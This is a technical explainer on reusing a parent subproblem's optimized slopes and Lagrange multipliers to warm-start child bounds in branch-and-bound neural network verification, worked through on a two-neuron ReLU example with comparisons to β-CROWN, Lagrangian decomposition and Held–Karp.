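# Reusing a parent's optimized parameters to bound its children in neural network verification

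## Bounding subproblems in branch and bound

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. In the standard example, an image classifier labels an image correctly, and each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. The permitted inputs form a box around the image. Let f(x) be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for one particular wrong class. If the minimum of f over the box is positive, no permitted change can raise the score of that wrong class above the score of the correct one.

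Many other requirements can be written in the same form. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) folds the requirement into the network's output layer, so the verifier always checks whether f stays above zero. Its method powers α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 international competition for such tools. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tool to neural controllers, where the box holds the states of a physical system and the sign of f determines whether the controller is stable. Papers differ on whether a minimum of exactly zero passes. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) allows zero in its definition of the property, and the worked example below needs that convention.

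The hidden ReLU neurons make the minimization non-convex and NP-hard. Each neuron returns its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has two linear pieces, and N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations of pieces. Gradient descent cannot guarantee the global minimum, because it can stop at a local minimum when lower values may exist elsewhere in the box.

### Relaxing a ReLU

Verifiers therefore start with a lower bound. They replace the problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is the true minimum, which proves the property. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the property may be false or the relaxation may be too loose.

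To relax a ReLU, a verifier needs intermediate bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the neuron's input z. When l ≥ 0 the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and when u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. Either way it is linear and needs no relaxing. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. For these the standard choice is the triangle relaxation. It allows the output y to be anything that satisfies

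- y ≥ 0,
- y ≥ z,
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The upper line is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), or one half when l = −1 and u = 1. Tighter intermediate bounds shrink this gap, which is why they strongly affect the final bound.

With a triangle at every unstable neuron, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which an off-the-shelf solver can minimize exactly. Bound propagation, which takes less computation, keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower edges with a single line y ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the triangle's own lower edges, and any slope in between gives a line that touches the triangle only at the origin.

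The verifier computes intermediate bounds the same way, treating the input to each neuron in every layer as the output of a smaller network and bounding it from below and above. De Palma and colleagues say that refreshing these bounds after a split would take thousands of bounding computations per subproblem for a medium-sized convolutional network, so their verifier computes them once, at the start. Wang and colleagues do much the same, but after each split they update the bounds of the neuron they split. Both groups accept looser relaxations so that they can examine more subproblems in the same time, and both report that this helped in most of their tests.

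### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows all of this at work. Let

f(x) = 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), with z1 = z2 = x and x in [−1, 1].

Both neurons receive the same input, so f(x) = ReLU(x). Its true minimum is 0, so the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds. A relaxation that handles the two neurons separately ignores that they share an input, so it cannot prove the property.

Both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. Bound propagation works backwards from the output. The first ReLU enters f with the positive coefficient 2, so a lower bound on f needs a lower bound on that neuron, which is αz1. The second enters with coefficient −1, so here the upper line is the relevant one, (z2 + 1)/2. Putting x in for both inputs gives

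f(x) ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = (2α − 0.5)x − 0.5.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, and a straight line takes its minimum over a box at a corner that depends only on the signs of its coefficients. No search is needed. The bound is

−|2α − 0.5| − 0.5.

The best bound is −0.5, at α = 0.25, where the line is flat. Other slopes give worse bounds, such as −1 at α = 0 and −2 at α = 1. A common default would give −2, since CROWN, the bound propagation method that Wang and colleagues extend, picks slope 1 whenever u is at least as large as −l.

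A better optimizer would not improve on −0.5, because the linear program with full triangles has the same minimum. It occurs at x = 0, where the first neuron outputs 0 and the relaxed second neuron outputs one half. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the best parameters of their method reach exactly the linear program's value when intermediate bounds are held fixed. The missing half is the gap under the second neuron's upper line, which α does not affect.

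### Any permitted value gives a bound

A real network may have thousands of slopes to choose, with no formula for choosing the best ones. An approximate search is acceptable because the bound holds at every permitted setting. For α, this is true because any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU.

The same holds for multipliers, by weak duality. Suppose the task is to minimize g(x) subject to a constraint c(x) ≤ 0. The relaxed problem drops the constraint and minimizes g(x) + λc(x), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for violating it. At the solution of the original problem, c(x) is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the value there. Minimizing over a larger set of x cannot raise it either, so the relaxed minimum is at or below the true minimum for every λ ≥ 0. If the constraint is an equality, the added term is zero at the solution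 and λ may have either sign.

Wang and colleagues show that the slope α equals the multiplier on the edge y ≥ z divided by the sum of the multipliers on the two lower edges, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. At α = 0.25 in the example, those multipliers are 0.5 on y ≥ z and 1.5 on y ≥ 0. Other verifiers use multipliers on other constraints. Lagrangian decomposition has multipliers ρ on the requirement that neighbouring layer subproblems assign the same value to a neuron's input, and β-CROWN adds multipliers β that enforce splits.

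### What one iteration does

An optimizer then searches for good parameter values. In each iteration it computes the bound at the current parameters, takes a step in the direction that raises the bound, and moves any parameter that has left its permitted range back inside. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one bound propagation to that of an ordinary gradient pass. The dual solvers of De Palma and colleagues likewise consist of the matrix operations used in a network's forward pass and backpropagation. An iteration therefore takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass, and graphics processors can run many such passes in parallel.

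The table shows plain gradient ascent on the two-neuron example, starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The slope of the bound is 2 in absolute value, so each step moves α by 0.2.

| Iteration | α | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Every row gives a valid bound, so the verifier could stop at any of them. The fifth step overshoots the peak at α = 0.25, and α would keep jumping between 0.2 and 0.4 if the step size stayed fixed. Real verifiers reduce the step size as they run. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 0.98 after each iteration, while De Palma and colleagues reduce it linearly to a tenth of its starting value.

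The number of iterations used to optimize each bound is a choice. Wang and colleagues run 20. De Palma and colleagues, comparing three dual solvers, ran them for 100, 160 and 260 iterations so that each would take about the same time. They also note that, both in theory and in practice, the gain per iteration falls as the bound approaches its optimum, and they suggest stopping around the point where the improvement starts to level off. After that, the time is usually better spent on splitting.

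### Splitting and pruning

The example has reached that point, since −0.5 is the best bound its relaxation can give. The remedy is branch and bound, in which the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two children. One child adds the constraint that the neuron's input is non-negative (a positive split), and the other that it is non-positive (a negative split). The neuron is linear within each child, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. Every input of the parent belongs to at least one child, so if the property holds in both children, it holds in the parent.

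The procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a batch of unproved subproblems. De Palma and colleagues take those with the lowest bounds, between 100 and 1,600 at a time.
2. Choose a neuron to split in each, usually with a cheap estimate of how much each candidate would raise the bound.
3. Compute a lower bound for all the children together.
4. Discard every child whose bound is positive, a step called pruning, and put the others back in the queue.

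The verifier also evaluates the real network at inputs from the bounding step. If the output is negative at any of them, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the search ends when the queue is empty. In principle the queue always empties, because once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear within it and the remaining problem can be solved exactly. In practice, according to Wang and colleagues, most runs finish or run out of time well before splitting gets that far.

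For control problems, Li and colleagues cut the input box instead of splitting neurons. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which splitting neurons worked better for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes case splitting combined with bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds on the same approach. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply it to networks that steer a system through many time steps.

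The time spent bounding each subproblem matters because there are so many of them. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, allowing an hour for each property and changing only the verifier's bounding method.

| Bounding method | Average subproblems | Average time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, exact solver | 7,014 | 1,352 | 25% |
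| Dual solver, 160 iterations | 147,347 | 776 | 19% |
| Bound propagation, no iterations | 725,628 | 2,418 | 66% |

The exact solver needed the fewest subproblems on average but was slow on each. Bound propagation without optimization was fast, but its bounds were so loose that two thirds of the properties timed out. The iterative solver did better than both. Hardware explains part of its lead over the exact solver, which ran on ordinary processors, but not its lead over plain propagation, which also ran on a graphics card. The iterative solver ran 160 iterations on each subproblem and averaged 147,347 subproblems per property, or more than 23 million iterations per property.

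Nearly all of that work goes into problems that differ by a single constraint from one already bounded. *E-Globe* (2026) uses this similarity in a solver for upper bounds, which updates the previous model where the split changed it and solves again from there. For lower bounds, a child can inherit its parent's final parameters (in the example, the slope α = 0.25) and, in some verifiers, the optimizer's internal state. Since a split changes so little of the problem, the inherited parameters may already be close to the child's best ones, so the optimizer could need only a few steps where a cold start would need many.

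## When a parent's bound carries over to its children

A child covers fewer inputs than its parent, so one would expect its lower bound to be at least as high. De Palma and colleagues state this as a guarantee and attach no conditions. But a child has more than one lower bound, depending on how far the optimizer has run, and the guarantee is really three separate claims:

- The child's true minimum is at least the parent's true minimum.
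- The child's best relaxed bound, at its own best parameters, is at least the parent's best relaxed bound.
- The child's starting bound, at parameters copied from the parent, is at least the bound the parent finished with.

A child's true minimum is never lower than its parent's, because every input of the child is also an input of the parent. If no input satisfies all the splits, the child is empty and its minimum counts as +∞. The two children together cover the parent, so the smaller of their true minima equals the parent's, and a split never raises the true minimum in both. When the computed bound rises in both children, the gain comes from a tighter relaxation.

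The two-neuron network from the previous section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) with z1 = z2 = x in [−1, 1], keeps the three claims apart. The parent's best bound is −0.5, at slope α = 0.25. Now split the second neuron. In the positive child it returns x, so f(x) ≥ 2αx − x, and the bound is −|2α − 1|. In the negative child it returns 0, so f(x) ≥ 2αx, and the bound is −2α. (Both formulas leave the split multiplier β at zero, which costs nothing here.)

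| | Parent | Positive child | Negative child |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best relaxed bound | −0.5 | 0, at α = 0.5 | 0, at α = 0 |
| Bound at the parent's α = 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the inherited slope, each child starts at exactly the parent's bound, so all of the improvement has to come from further optimization. This is still better than starting from CROWN's default slope of 1, which would give initial bounds of −1 for the positive child and −2 for the negative child.

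### Nested relaxations

The best relaxed bound is a minimum over a relaxed set, which contains points that the real network cannot produce. If the child's relaxed set lies inside the parent's, the child's minimum cannot be lower than the parent's. The verifier builds each child's relaxation from that child's own limits and constraints, so having fewer inputs does not guarantee this nesting.

For the starting bound, the argument has to work at fixed multipliers. Let v stand for all the variables of the relaxed problem, and let L(v, ρ) be the objective plus the constraints that the multipliers ρ price. Let V_P and V_C be the sets over which the parent and the child minimize L. The bounds at ρ are then

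q_P(ρ) = min of L(v, ρ) over v in V_P,

q_C(ρ) = min of L(v, ρ) over v in V_C.

If V_C lies inside V_P and L is the same function in both problems, then q_C(ρ) ≥ q_P(ρ) for every ρ, because the minimum over a subset cannot be lower. Setting ρ to the parent's final multipliers proves the claim about the starting bound. Taking the maximum over ρ on both sides proves the claim about the best relaxed bound. The parent's multipliers need not be optimal, so the argument also holds when the parent's optimizer stopped early.

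Lagrangian decomposition fits this pattern as long as the intermediate bounds stay fixed. In the plane of a neuron's input z and output y, the triangle relaxation has corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A positive split leaves only the triangle's edge from (0, 0) to (u, u), and a negative split leaves only its edge from (l, 0) to (0, 0). The solver of De Palma and colleagues finds each unstable neuron's contribution by evaluating a linear function at the three corners and keeping the smallest value. After a split, it compares only two of those values, so the result cannot fall. Every neuron input also keeps its multiplier, so the child can use the parent's ρ without conversion.

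### When the child has different variables

Other formulations attach multipliers to constraints that a split removes. In that case, nesting guarantees that some setting of the child's parameters gives a bound at least as good as the parent's, but copying the parent's parameters unchanged may not give that bound.

Splitting the first neuron of the example shows the difference. At the parent's optimum, its multipliers are 0.5 on y1 ≥ z1 and 1.5 on y1 ≥ 0. The positive child has neither constraint. It has y1 = z1 and z1 ≥ 0 instead, and β is the multiplier on z1 ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, its bound is the minimum over x of

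2x − βx − (x + 1)/2.

Since y1 = z1 and z1 ≥ 0 imply y1 ≥ 0, the parent's multiplier of 1.5 can move to the constraint z1 ≥ 0. With β = 1.5, the terms in x cancel and the child's initial bound is −0.5, the same as its parent's. If the verifier instead sets β to zero because the split removed the neuron's slope, the expression becomes 1.5x − 0.5 and the child's initial bound is −2.

The same conversion works for any pair of nested linear programs, provided the child's is feasible. Each parent constraint follows from a combination of the child's constraints with permitted multipliers, so the verifier can pass the parent's multiplier on to the constraints in that combination. This took one line here, but it can be harder in other formulations, where an implied constraint may depend on many neurons in earlier layers.

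### The same argument in integer programming

The proof at fixed multipliers uses no property of neural networks, so it applies to Lagrangian relaxation in general. Researchers in integer programming combined Lagrangian relaxation with branch and bound decades earlier. An early example is Held and Karp (1971), *The traveling-salesman problem and minimum spanning trees*, which studied the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. It bounded the length of that tour using a simpler structure called a 1-tree. A 1-tree consists of a tree that connects all the cities except one, plus two edges that join the remaining city to the tree. Every tour is a 1-tree in which each city has exactly two edges, and the shortest 1-tree is easy to compute.

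The relaxation drops the two-edge requirement and prices violations of it. If π_i is the multiplier for city i and d_i is the number of edges at that city, the bound is

w(π) = min over all 1-trees of [length + Σ π_i (d_i − 2)].

The sum is zero for any tour, so w(π) never exceeds the length of the shortest tour. Each iteration finds the minimum-weight 1-tree at the current multipliers, then raises π_i at cities with more than two edges and lowers it at cities with fewer than two. Held and Karp used this kind of bound inside a branch-and-bound search and found proven optimal tours for every problem they tried, up to 64 cities. They describe their search trees as minuscule compared with those usual for such problems.

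When the search branches by requiring or forbidding an edge, each child allows fewer 1-trees and every city keeps its multiplier. Both conditions of the proof hold, so the parent's multipliers give each child a starting bound at least as high as the parent's.

Lagrangian decomposition also predates its use in verification. De Palma and colleagues credit it to a 1987 paper by Guignard and Kim. The method gives each part of a problem its own copy of the shared variables and uses Lagrange multipliers to penalize disagreement between the copies.

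### Recomputed intermediate bounds

In the travelling salesman problem, a branch only removes 1-trees. In a neural network, a split can also change the intermediate bounds of neurons in later layers, which changes the shape of those neurons' relaxations. If the verifier recomputes these bounds, they may be looser than the parent's, even though the child covers fewer inputs.

This happens because propagation methods choose slopes by rules of thumb. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has input w = ReLU(z) − z, where z lies in [−1, 1]. CROWN bounds ReLU(z) from below with slope 1 because the upper limit on z is at least as large in magnitude as the lower limit, which gives w ≥ z − z = 0. If a split elsewhere lowers the upper limit on z to 0.8, the rule switches to slope 0, which gives w ≥ −z ≥ −0.8, even though the true lower limit on w is still 0. The later neuron, which was stable in the parent,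 is therefore treated as unstable in the child and needs a triangle relaxation. The child's relaxation no longer lies inside the parent's, so neither its best relaxed bound nor its starting bound is guaranteed to match the parent's.

The fix is to intersect the parent's and child's limits, keeping the larger l and the smaller u for each neuron. This is sound (it never excludes a value the child can take) because the parent's limits hold for every input of the child. Plain interval arithmetic does not need this fix, since narrower input intervals never produce wider output intervals.

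Another way to preserve nesting is to never recompute the intermediate bounds. De Palma and colleagues compared this policy with recomputing them, using the same time limit, on the 3,172-ReLU classifier from the previous section (Base) and two larger ones (Wide and Deep). Both policies used the same propagation methods for these bounds.

| Network | Subproblems, updated after each split | Subproblems, root only | Time (s), updated | Time (s), root only |
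|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56,824 | 97,219 | 384.6 | 329.5 |
| Wide | 15,750 | 43,953 | 248.2 | 230.3 |
| Deep | 490 | 534 | 18.0 | 11.4 |

These are averages per property. Updating the limits gave smaller trees on all three networks, so the recomputed limits were tighter overall, even if cases like the one above occurred. Keeping the root's limits was still faster every time, and it lets their final verifier satisfy the nesting condition without intersecting anything.

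### A missing upper limit

Nesting can also fail when the intermediate bounds stay fixed. In the linear program that Wang and colleagues relate to β-CROWN, a positively split neuron satisfies y = z and z ≥ 0, with no upper limit on z. The parent's triangle limits z to at most u, because y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) imply z ≤ u. So the split replaces the triangle with a ray that starts at the origin and continues past the corner (u, u). In the negative child, the ray runs in the other direction, past (l, 0).

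Omitting the limit often makes no difference to the best bound, because the rest of the program already implies that limit. A first-layer neuron's input is a linear function of x, so the input box restricts it to the right range. For a deeper neuron whose limits came from bound propagation, the linear program is at least as tight as the propagation, provided it uses the same limits in the earlier layers. The omission matters when u is tighter than the bound implied by the relaxation of the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues had such limits in their tests on several small fully connected networks, where they spent up to 80% of the time budget computing some intermediate bounds by mixed-integer programming, which can treat ReLUs exactly.

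Adding a third neuron to the example shows the effect. Let its input be w = 0.25 − f(x), and let the new network's output be −ReLU(w). Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, an exact solver finds that w lies between −0.75 and 0.25. The relaxation of the first two neurons allows f to fall to −0.5, which would put w at 0.75. In the parent, the triangle on the third neuron keeps w at or below 0.25, so the best bound on the output is −0.25. After a positive split on that neuron, the program no longer enforces w ≤ 0.25, and the best bound drops to −0.75. The true minimum is −0.25 in both problems. Adding w ≤ 0.25 to the child, with its own multiplier, would restore the parent's bound.

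The same omission would be more harmful in Lagrangian decomposition, where each layer's subproblem minimizes a linear function without taking the earlier layers into account. If that function decreases along the ray, its minimum is −∞. De Palma and colleagues avoid this by including l ≤ z ≤ u in every layer's constraints, for both split and unsplit neurons.

### Taking the larger of the two bounds

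The parent's bound holds for every input of the parent, including all of the child's, so it remains valid for the child however poor the child's relaxation is. A verifier can therefore always report the larger of the two bounds. The published pseudocode for β-CROWN has no such step and stores the bound computed for each child unchanged.

The comparison is useful even with nested relaxations and correctly copied multipliers, because an optimizer step can lower the bound. In the gradient ascent example of the previous section, the fifth step lowered the bound from −0.6 to −0.8. The supergradient solver of De Palma and colleagues, as published, returns the bound from the last iteration rather than the best one found, so a child's bound could start equal to its parent's and end lower.

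However, taking the maximum cannot prune a child. The verifier split the parent because its bound was too low to prove the property, and the same bound is too low for the child. The maximum does affect the order in which the verifier visits subproblems, if it sorts them by bound, and the overall lower bound it can report if it stops early.

Taking the maximum also doesn't change the optimizer's β. In the earlier example, the positive child of the first neuron starts with β = 0 and a bound of −2. Wang and colleagues use Adam, a gradient method that moves by the full step size when the gradient is constant, as it is here, and their step size for β starts at 0.05. Their 20 iterations, with the step size shrinking as described above, would bring β to about 0.83 and the bound to about −1.17. The verifier could report the parent's −0.5, but the optimizer would have used all 20 iterations to recover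 part of a bound the verifier already had. If this child is split, its children inherit β = 0.83. Intersecting the intermediate bounds is more useful here because it improves the relaxation being optimized.

### Copied limits and reused proofs

Warm starting and copying intermediate bounds have different consequences, but they are easy to confuse, partly because verifiers often do both. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that never updates its intermediate bounds after a split and also starts each subproblem's dual variables from the parent's values.

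Warm starting copies parameters, or a simplex basis when the verifier uses an exact linear programming solver. These only determine where the optimization begins. Poor values waste iterations, but the bound stays valid, and the optimizer can recover with enough iterations. Intermediate bounds limit the values that neurons inside the network can take. They are safe to copy from a parent to a child, but not from one child to its sibling, whose inputs may violate them. They also fix the relaxation, so optimizing the final bound's parameters cannot make up for loose intermediate bounds. A verifier can copy either without the other. For example, in their earlier experiments, De Palma and colleagues inherited multipliers but recomputed the intermediate bounds after every split.

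Reusing a proof tree is a different technique, for when someone modifies a network after verifying it, for example by retraining or compressing it. The verifier keeps the list of splits that proved the property for the old network and tries the same splits on the new one. This can save searching for good splits, but the verifier still has to recompute every bound before it can prune anything. The modified network is not a restriction of the original, so its true minimum may be lower and none of the three inequalities applies.

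## Reusing multipliers in Lagrangian decomposition

In β-CROWN, a split removes constraints that carry multipliers, so the parent's values must be converted before a child can use them. Lagrangian decomposition avoids this conversion because its multipliers are on equalities that every subproblem contains. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) proposed this dual for bounding networks, and De Palma and colleagues built a complete verifier around it a year later. In both, each child starts from its parent's final multipliers, ρ.

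### Cutting the network into pieces

The derivation starts from the linear program that relaxes each unstable ReLU to a triangle. Let Z_k be the vector of inputs to the ReLUs in layer k, and Y_k the vector of their outputs. In a network with n linear layers, Z_1 = W_1 x + b_1 and Z_(k+1) = W_(k+1) Y_k + b_(k+1), with weights W and biases b. The last of these, Z_n, is f(x), the single number to be minimized.

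Bunel and colleagues sort the constraints into n groups:

- Piece 0 holds the input box and the first linear layer.
- Piece k, for k from 1 to n − 1, holds the relaxed ReLUs of layer k and the linear layer that follows them.

Neighbouring pieces share only one set of variables, Z_k, which piece k − 1 produces and piece k feeds into its ReLUs. The decomposition gives each piece its own copy, Z_k^A for piece k − 1 and Z_k^B for piece k, and adds the constraint Z_k^A = Z_k^B so that the minimum is unchanged.

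The relaxation step drops those equalities and prices any disagreement between the copies:

q(ρ) = min [ Z_n^A + Σ ρ_k · (Z_k^B − Z_k^A) ],

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and the minimum is over all variables that satisfy the constraints inside each piece. Since ρ prices equalities, every value of it gives a valid lower bound, and an optimizer never has to move its entries back into a permitted range.

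Each hidden neuron, stable or not, has one multiplier. The 3,172-ReLU classifier from the earlier experiments therefore has 3,172 multipliers in every subproblem, which take up about 13 kilobytes in single precision.

### Solving each piece

Without the equalities, no variable appears in two pieces, so each piece can be minimized separately. Piece 0 is the linear function −ρ_1 · (W_1 x + b_1), and minimizing it over the input box only requires checking the signs of its coefficients.

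In the other pieces, substituting W_(k+1) Y_k + b_(k+1) for Z_(k+1)^A leaves a cost that is linear in the neurons' inputs and outputs. Each neuron has its own triangle, so the piece separates again, into one small problem per neuron. For a neuron with input z, output y and multiplier ρ, the task is to minimize

ρz + cy,

where c is the weight that the rest of the network places on y. In the last hidden layer, c is the neuron's output weight. In earlier layers, it is the neuron's entry in −W_(k+1)ᵀ ρ_(k+1), which takes one backward multiplication to compute. A linear function over a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, so the solver evaluates three numbers and keeps the smallest:

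| Corner (z, y) | Cost |
|---|---|
| (l, 0) | ρl |
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (u, u) | (ρ + c)u |

For a stable neuron, a line segment replaces the triangle, and the solver compares the values at its two endpoints. Without the limits l and u, there would be no endpoints to compare, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that a nonzero ρ is then unlikely to give a finite bound. The sum of all the minima and the constant terms from the biases is exactly q(ρ).

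The two-neuron example has one hidden layer, with output weights 2 and −1. Write its multipliers as ρ = (r, s). Both neurons receive x, so piece 0 minimizes −(r + s)x over [−1, 1], and

q(r, s) = −|r + s| + min{−r, 0, r + 2} + min{−s, 0, s − 1}.

At ρ = (−0.5, 0.5), the three terms are 0, 0 and −0.5, which gives the parent's best bound of −0.5. No other ρ gives this bound, because the last term never exceeds −0.5 and reaches it only at s = 0.5, where the first term is zero only at r = −0.5.

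### Two solvers

As a function of ρ, each term of q is the smallest of several linear functions. This makes q concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower peak, but it also gives q creases where no gradient exists. The solvers use a supergradient instead, which is the slope of any flat surface that touches q at the current point and lies on or above it everywhere else. One is available for free after evaluating q, because it is the disagreement between the copies at the minimizing values:

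supergradient for layer k = Z_k^B − Z_k^A.

The supergradient solver adds a multiple of this vector to ρ. If a neuron's input has a larger value in the piece that uses it than in the piece that produces it, the neuron's multiplier rises, which penalizes large values in the first piece and rewards them in the second. If all copies are equal, the supergradient is zero and ρ is optimal. Both groups use Adam to scale the steps in their experiments.

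The copies jump from corner to corner as ρ changes, which makes progress uneven. Bunel and colleagues therefore offer a second solver, based on proximal maximization, that adds a quadratic penalty to the price of disagreement:

Σ ‖Z_k^B − Z_k^A‖² / (2η_k).

With the penalty included, the pieces interact and no longer have a closed-form solution, so the solver uses the Frank–Wolfe method. It replaces the penalized objective with a linear approximation at the current copies, minimizes that approximation with the same corner comparisons as before, and moves the copies part of the way towards the result. The objective is quadratic in the fraction moved, so the best fraction has a formula. The solver does this one layer at a time. After two passes through the network, it updates ρ by (Z_k^B − Z_k^A)/η_k, so a larger η_k means smaller updates.

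Either solver can stop at any iteration. Bunel and colleagues contrast this with the dual simplex method in commercial solvers, whose iterations are so slow that stopping early saves little time and makes the bound much looser. The proximal solver also needs starting values for the copies, which it takes from the minimizers of q at the starting ρ. Either solver can therefore start on a child with only the parent's ρ.

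### What a split changes

Splitting a neuron changes one of the small problems: a positive split removes the corner (l, 0), and a negative split removes (u, u). The term for that neuron becomes

- min{0, (ρ + c)u} in the positive child,
- min{ρl, 0} in the negative child.

The equality Z_k^A = Z_k^B remains because the two pieces must still agree on the neuron's input, whichever side of zero it falls on. So ρ keeps its size and meaning. If the child's intermediate bounds lie within the parent's, then by the nesting argument of the previous section, ρ gives the child a starting bound at least as high as the parent's final bound.

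When all other limits stay fixed, only the split neuron's term can change at the same ρ, and it rises only if the removed corner was the unique minimizer. The two children remove different corners, so at most one of them can start with a higher bound than the parent's.

Often neither child starts with a better bound than the parent when it reuses the parent's multipliers ρ. Suppose ρ is optimal for the parent and the relaxed solution places the split neuron off the graph of the ReLU. That point minimizes the neuron's cost over the triangle. It lies either inside the triangle or on its upper edge, and a linear function can have its minimum there only if the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) are also minimizers. Each child keeps one of those corners, so both start at the parent's bound. Such neurons are still the ones worth splitting, because a relaxed solution on the ReLU's graph remains feasible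 in at least one child, and that child's best relaxed bound then cannot improve if the other limits are unchanged.

Some splits leave a child with no inputs. If the relaxation is tight enough to be infeasible too, q has no maximum, and the optimizer can raise the bound until it is positive and the verifier prunes the child. The starting bound from the inherited ρ doesn't reveal this, because it is finite as usual.

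Multipliers can also be reused with activations other than ReLU. De Palma and colleagues also solve the pieces in closed form for sigmoid neurons, whose relaxation has curved edges. Splitting a sigmoid neuron divides its input range into intervals, and the convex region for each interval lies inside the region for the whole range, so ρ carries over as it does for ReLUs.

### The four children of the example

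Splitting either neuron in the example produces two children. For each child, the table lists the bound at the parent's ρ = (−0.5, 0.5) and the best bound that child can reach.

| Child | Split neuron's term at the parent's ρ | Starting bound | Best bound | Reached at ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 | min{0, 1.5} = 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| z1 ≤ 0 | min{0.5, 0} = 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
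| z2 ≥ 0 | min{0, −0.5} = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| z2 ≤ 0 | min{−0.5, 0} = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Splitting the first neuron does not raise the bound, because the parent's relaxed solution has z1 = 0 and y1 = 0. This point lies on the ReLU's graph, so the solution remains feasible in both children. The inherited ρ is therefore already optimal for both children, and further iterations would not improve it.

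In the child with z1 ≥ 0, β-CROWN needed β = 1.5 to start at the parent's bound. The table shows the same number at the corner (1, 1), where r + 2 = 1.5. In Lagrangian decomposition, the constraint z1 ≥ 0 is part of the neuron's own small problem, so the solver accounts for it without a separate multiplier.

Splitting the second neuron does help, because the relaxed solution has z2 = 0 and y2 = 0.5, which is not on the activation function's graph. Every ρ between (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) is optimal in the positive child, while the only optimum in the negative child is (0, 0). The inherited ρ lies halfway between the two children's optima, so the optimizer has to move it in opposite directions.

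The next table shows plain supergradient steps of size 0.2 for the positive child. When r + s = 0, any x minimizes piece 0, and the formula of De Palma and colleagues sets x to its upper limit, 1.

| Step | ρ | Copies from piece 0 | Copies used by the ReLUs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (−0.7, 0.5) | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.7 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
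| 3 | (−0.7, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.9, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.1 |
| 5 | (−1.1, 0.9) | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | −0.3 |
| 6 | (−0.9, 1.3) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.4 |
| 7 | (−1.1, 1.1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first step makes the bound worse than the parent's, even though it follows a correct supergradient. A supergradient step is guaranteed to bring ρ closer to the set of optima only if it is short enough. After seven steps, the bound reaches zero and proves the property for this child. In the negative child, the bound never rises above −0.1 with the same step size, because the iterates circle the single optimum at (0, 0) without reaching it.

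### Starting the root from bound propagation

The root has no parent, so it needs another source for ρ. Setting ρ = 0 gives a valid but loose bound, the same one as interval arithmetic, which is −1 in the example. Proposition 3 of De Palma and colleagues gives a better option. For any bound obtained by propagating lines through a ReLU network, a single backward pass finds a ρ at which q equals that bound.

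The pass works from the output towards the input. At each neuron it has a coefficient c on the output y, replaces the ReLU by a line, and obtains a coefficient on the input z equal to c times the line's slope. The neuron's multiplier is that coefficient with its sign reversed. Its small problem then becomes

minimize c · (y − slope × z).

If c is positive, propagation uses a lower line through the origin. The output y never falls below that line, so the minimum is 0. If c is negative, propagation uses the triangle's upper edge. Here y exceeds slope × z by at most the edge's height at z = 0, so the minimum is c times that height. These minima are the constants that bound propagation collects, and piece 0 minimizes the remaining linear function of x. A stable neuron contributes nothing, since its line matches the ReLU.

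In the example, the first neuron has c = 2 and a lower line of slope α, and the second has c = −1 and an upper edge of slope 0.5. This gives the multipliers ρ = (−2α, 0.5), and substituting them into q gives −|2α − 0.5| − 0.5, the formula from the first section. CROWN's default slope, α = 1, therefore starts the root at (−2, 0.5). The best slope, α = 0.25, would start it at (−0.5, 0.5), the optimum of the decomposition dual.

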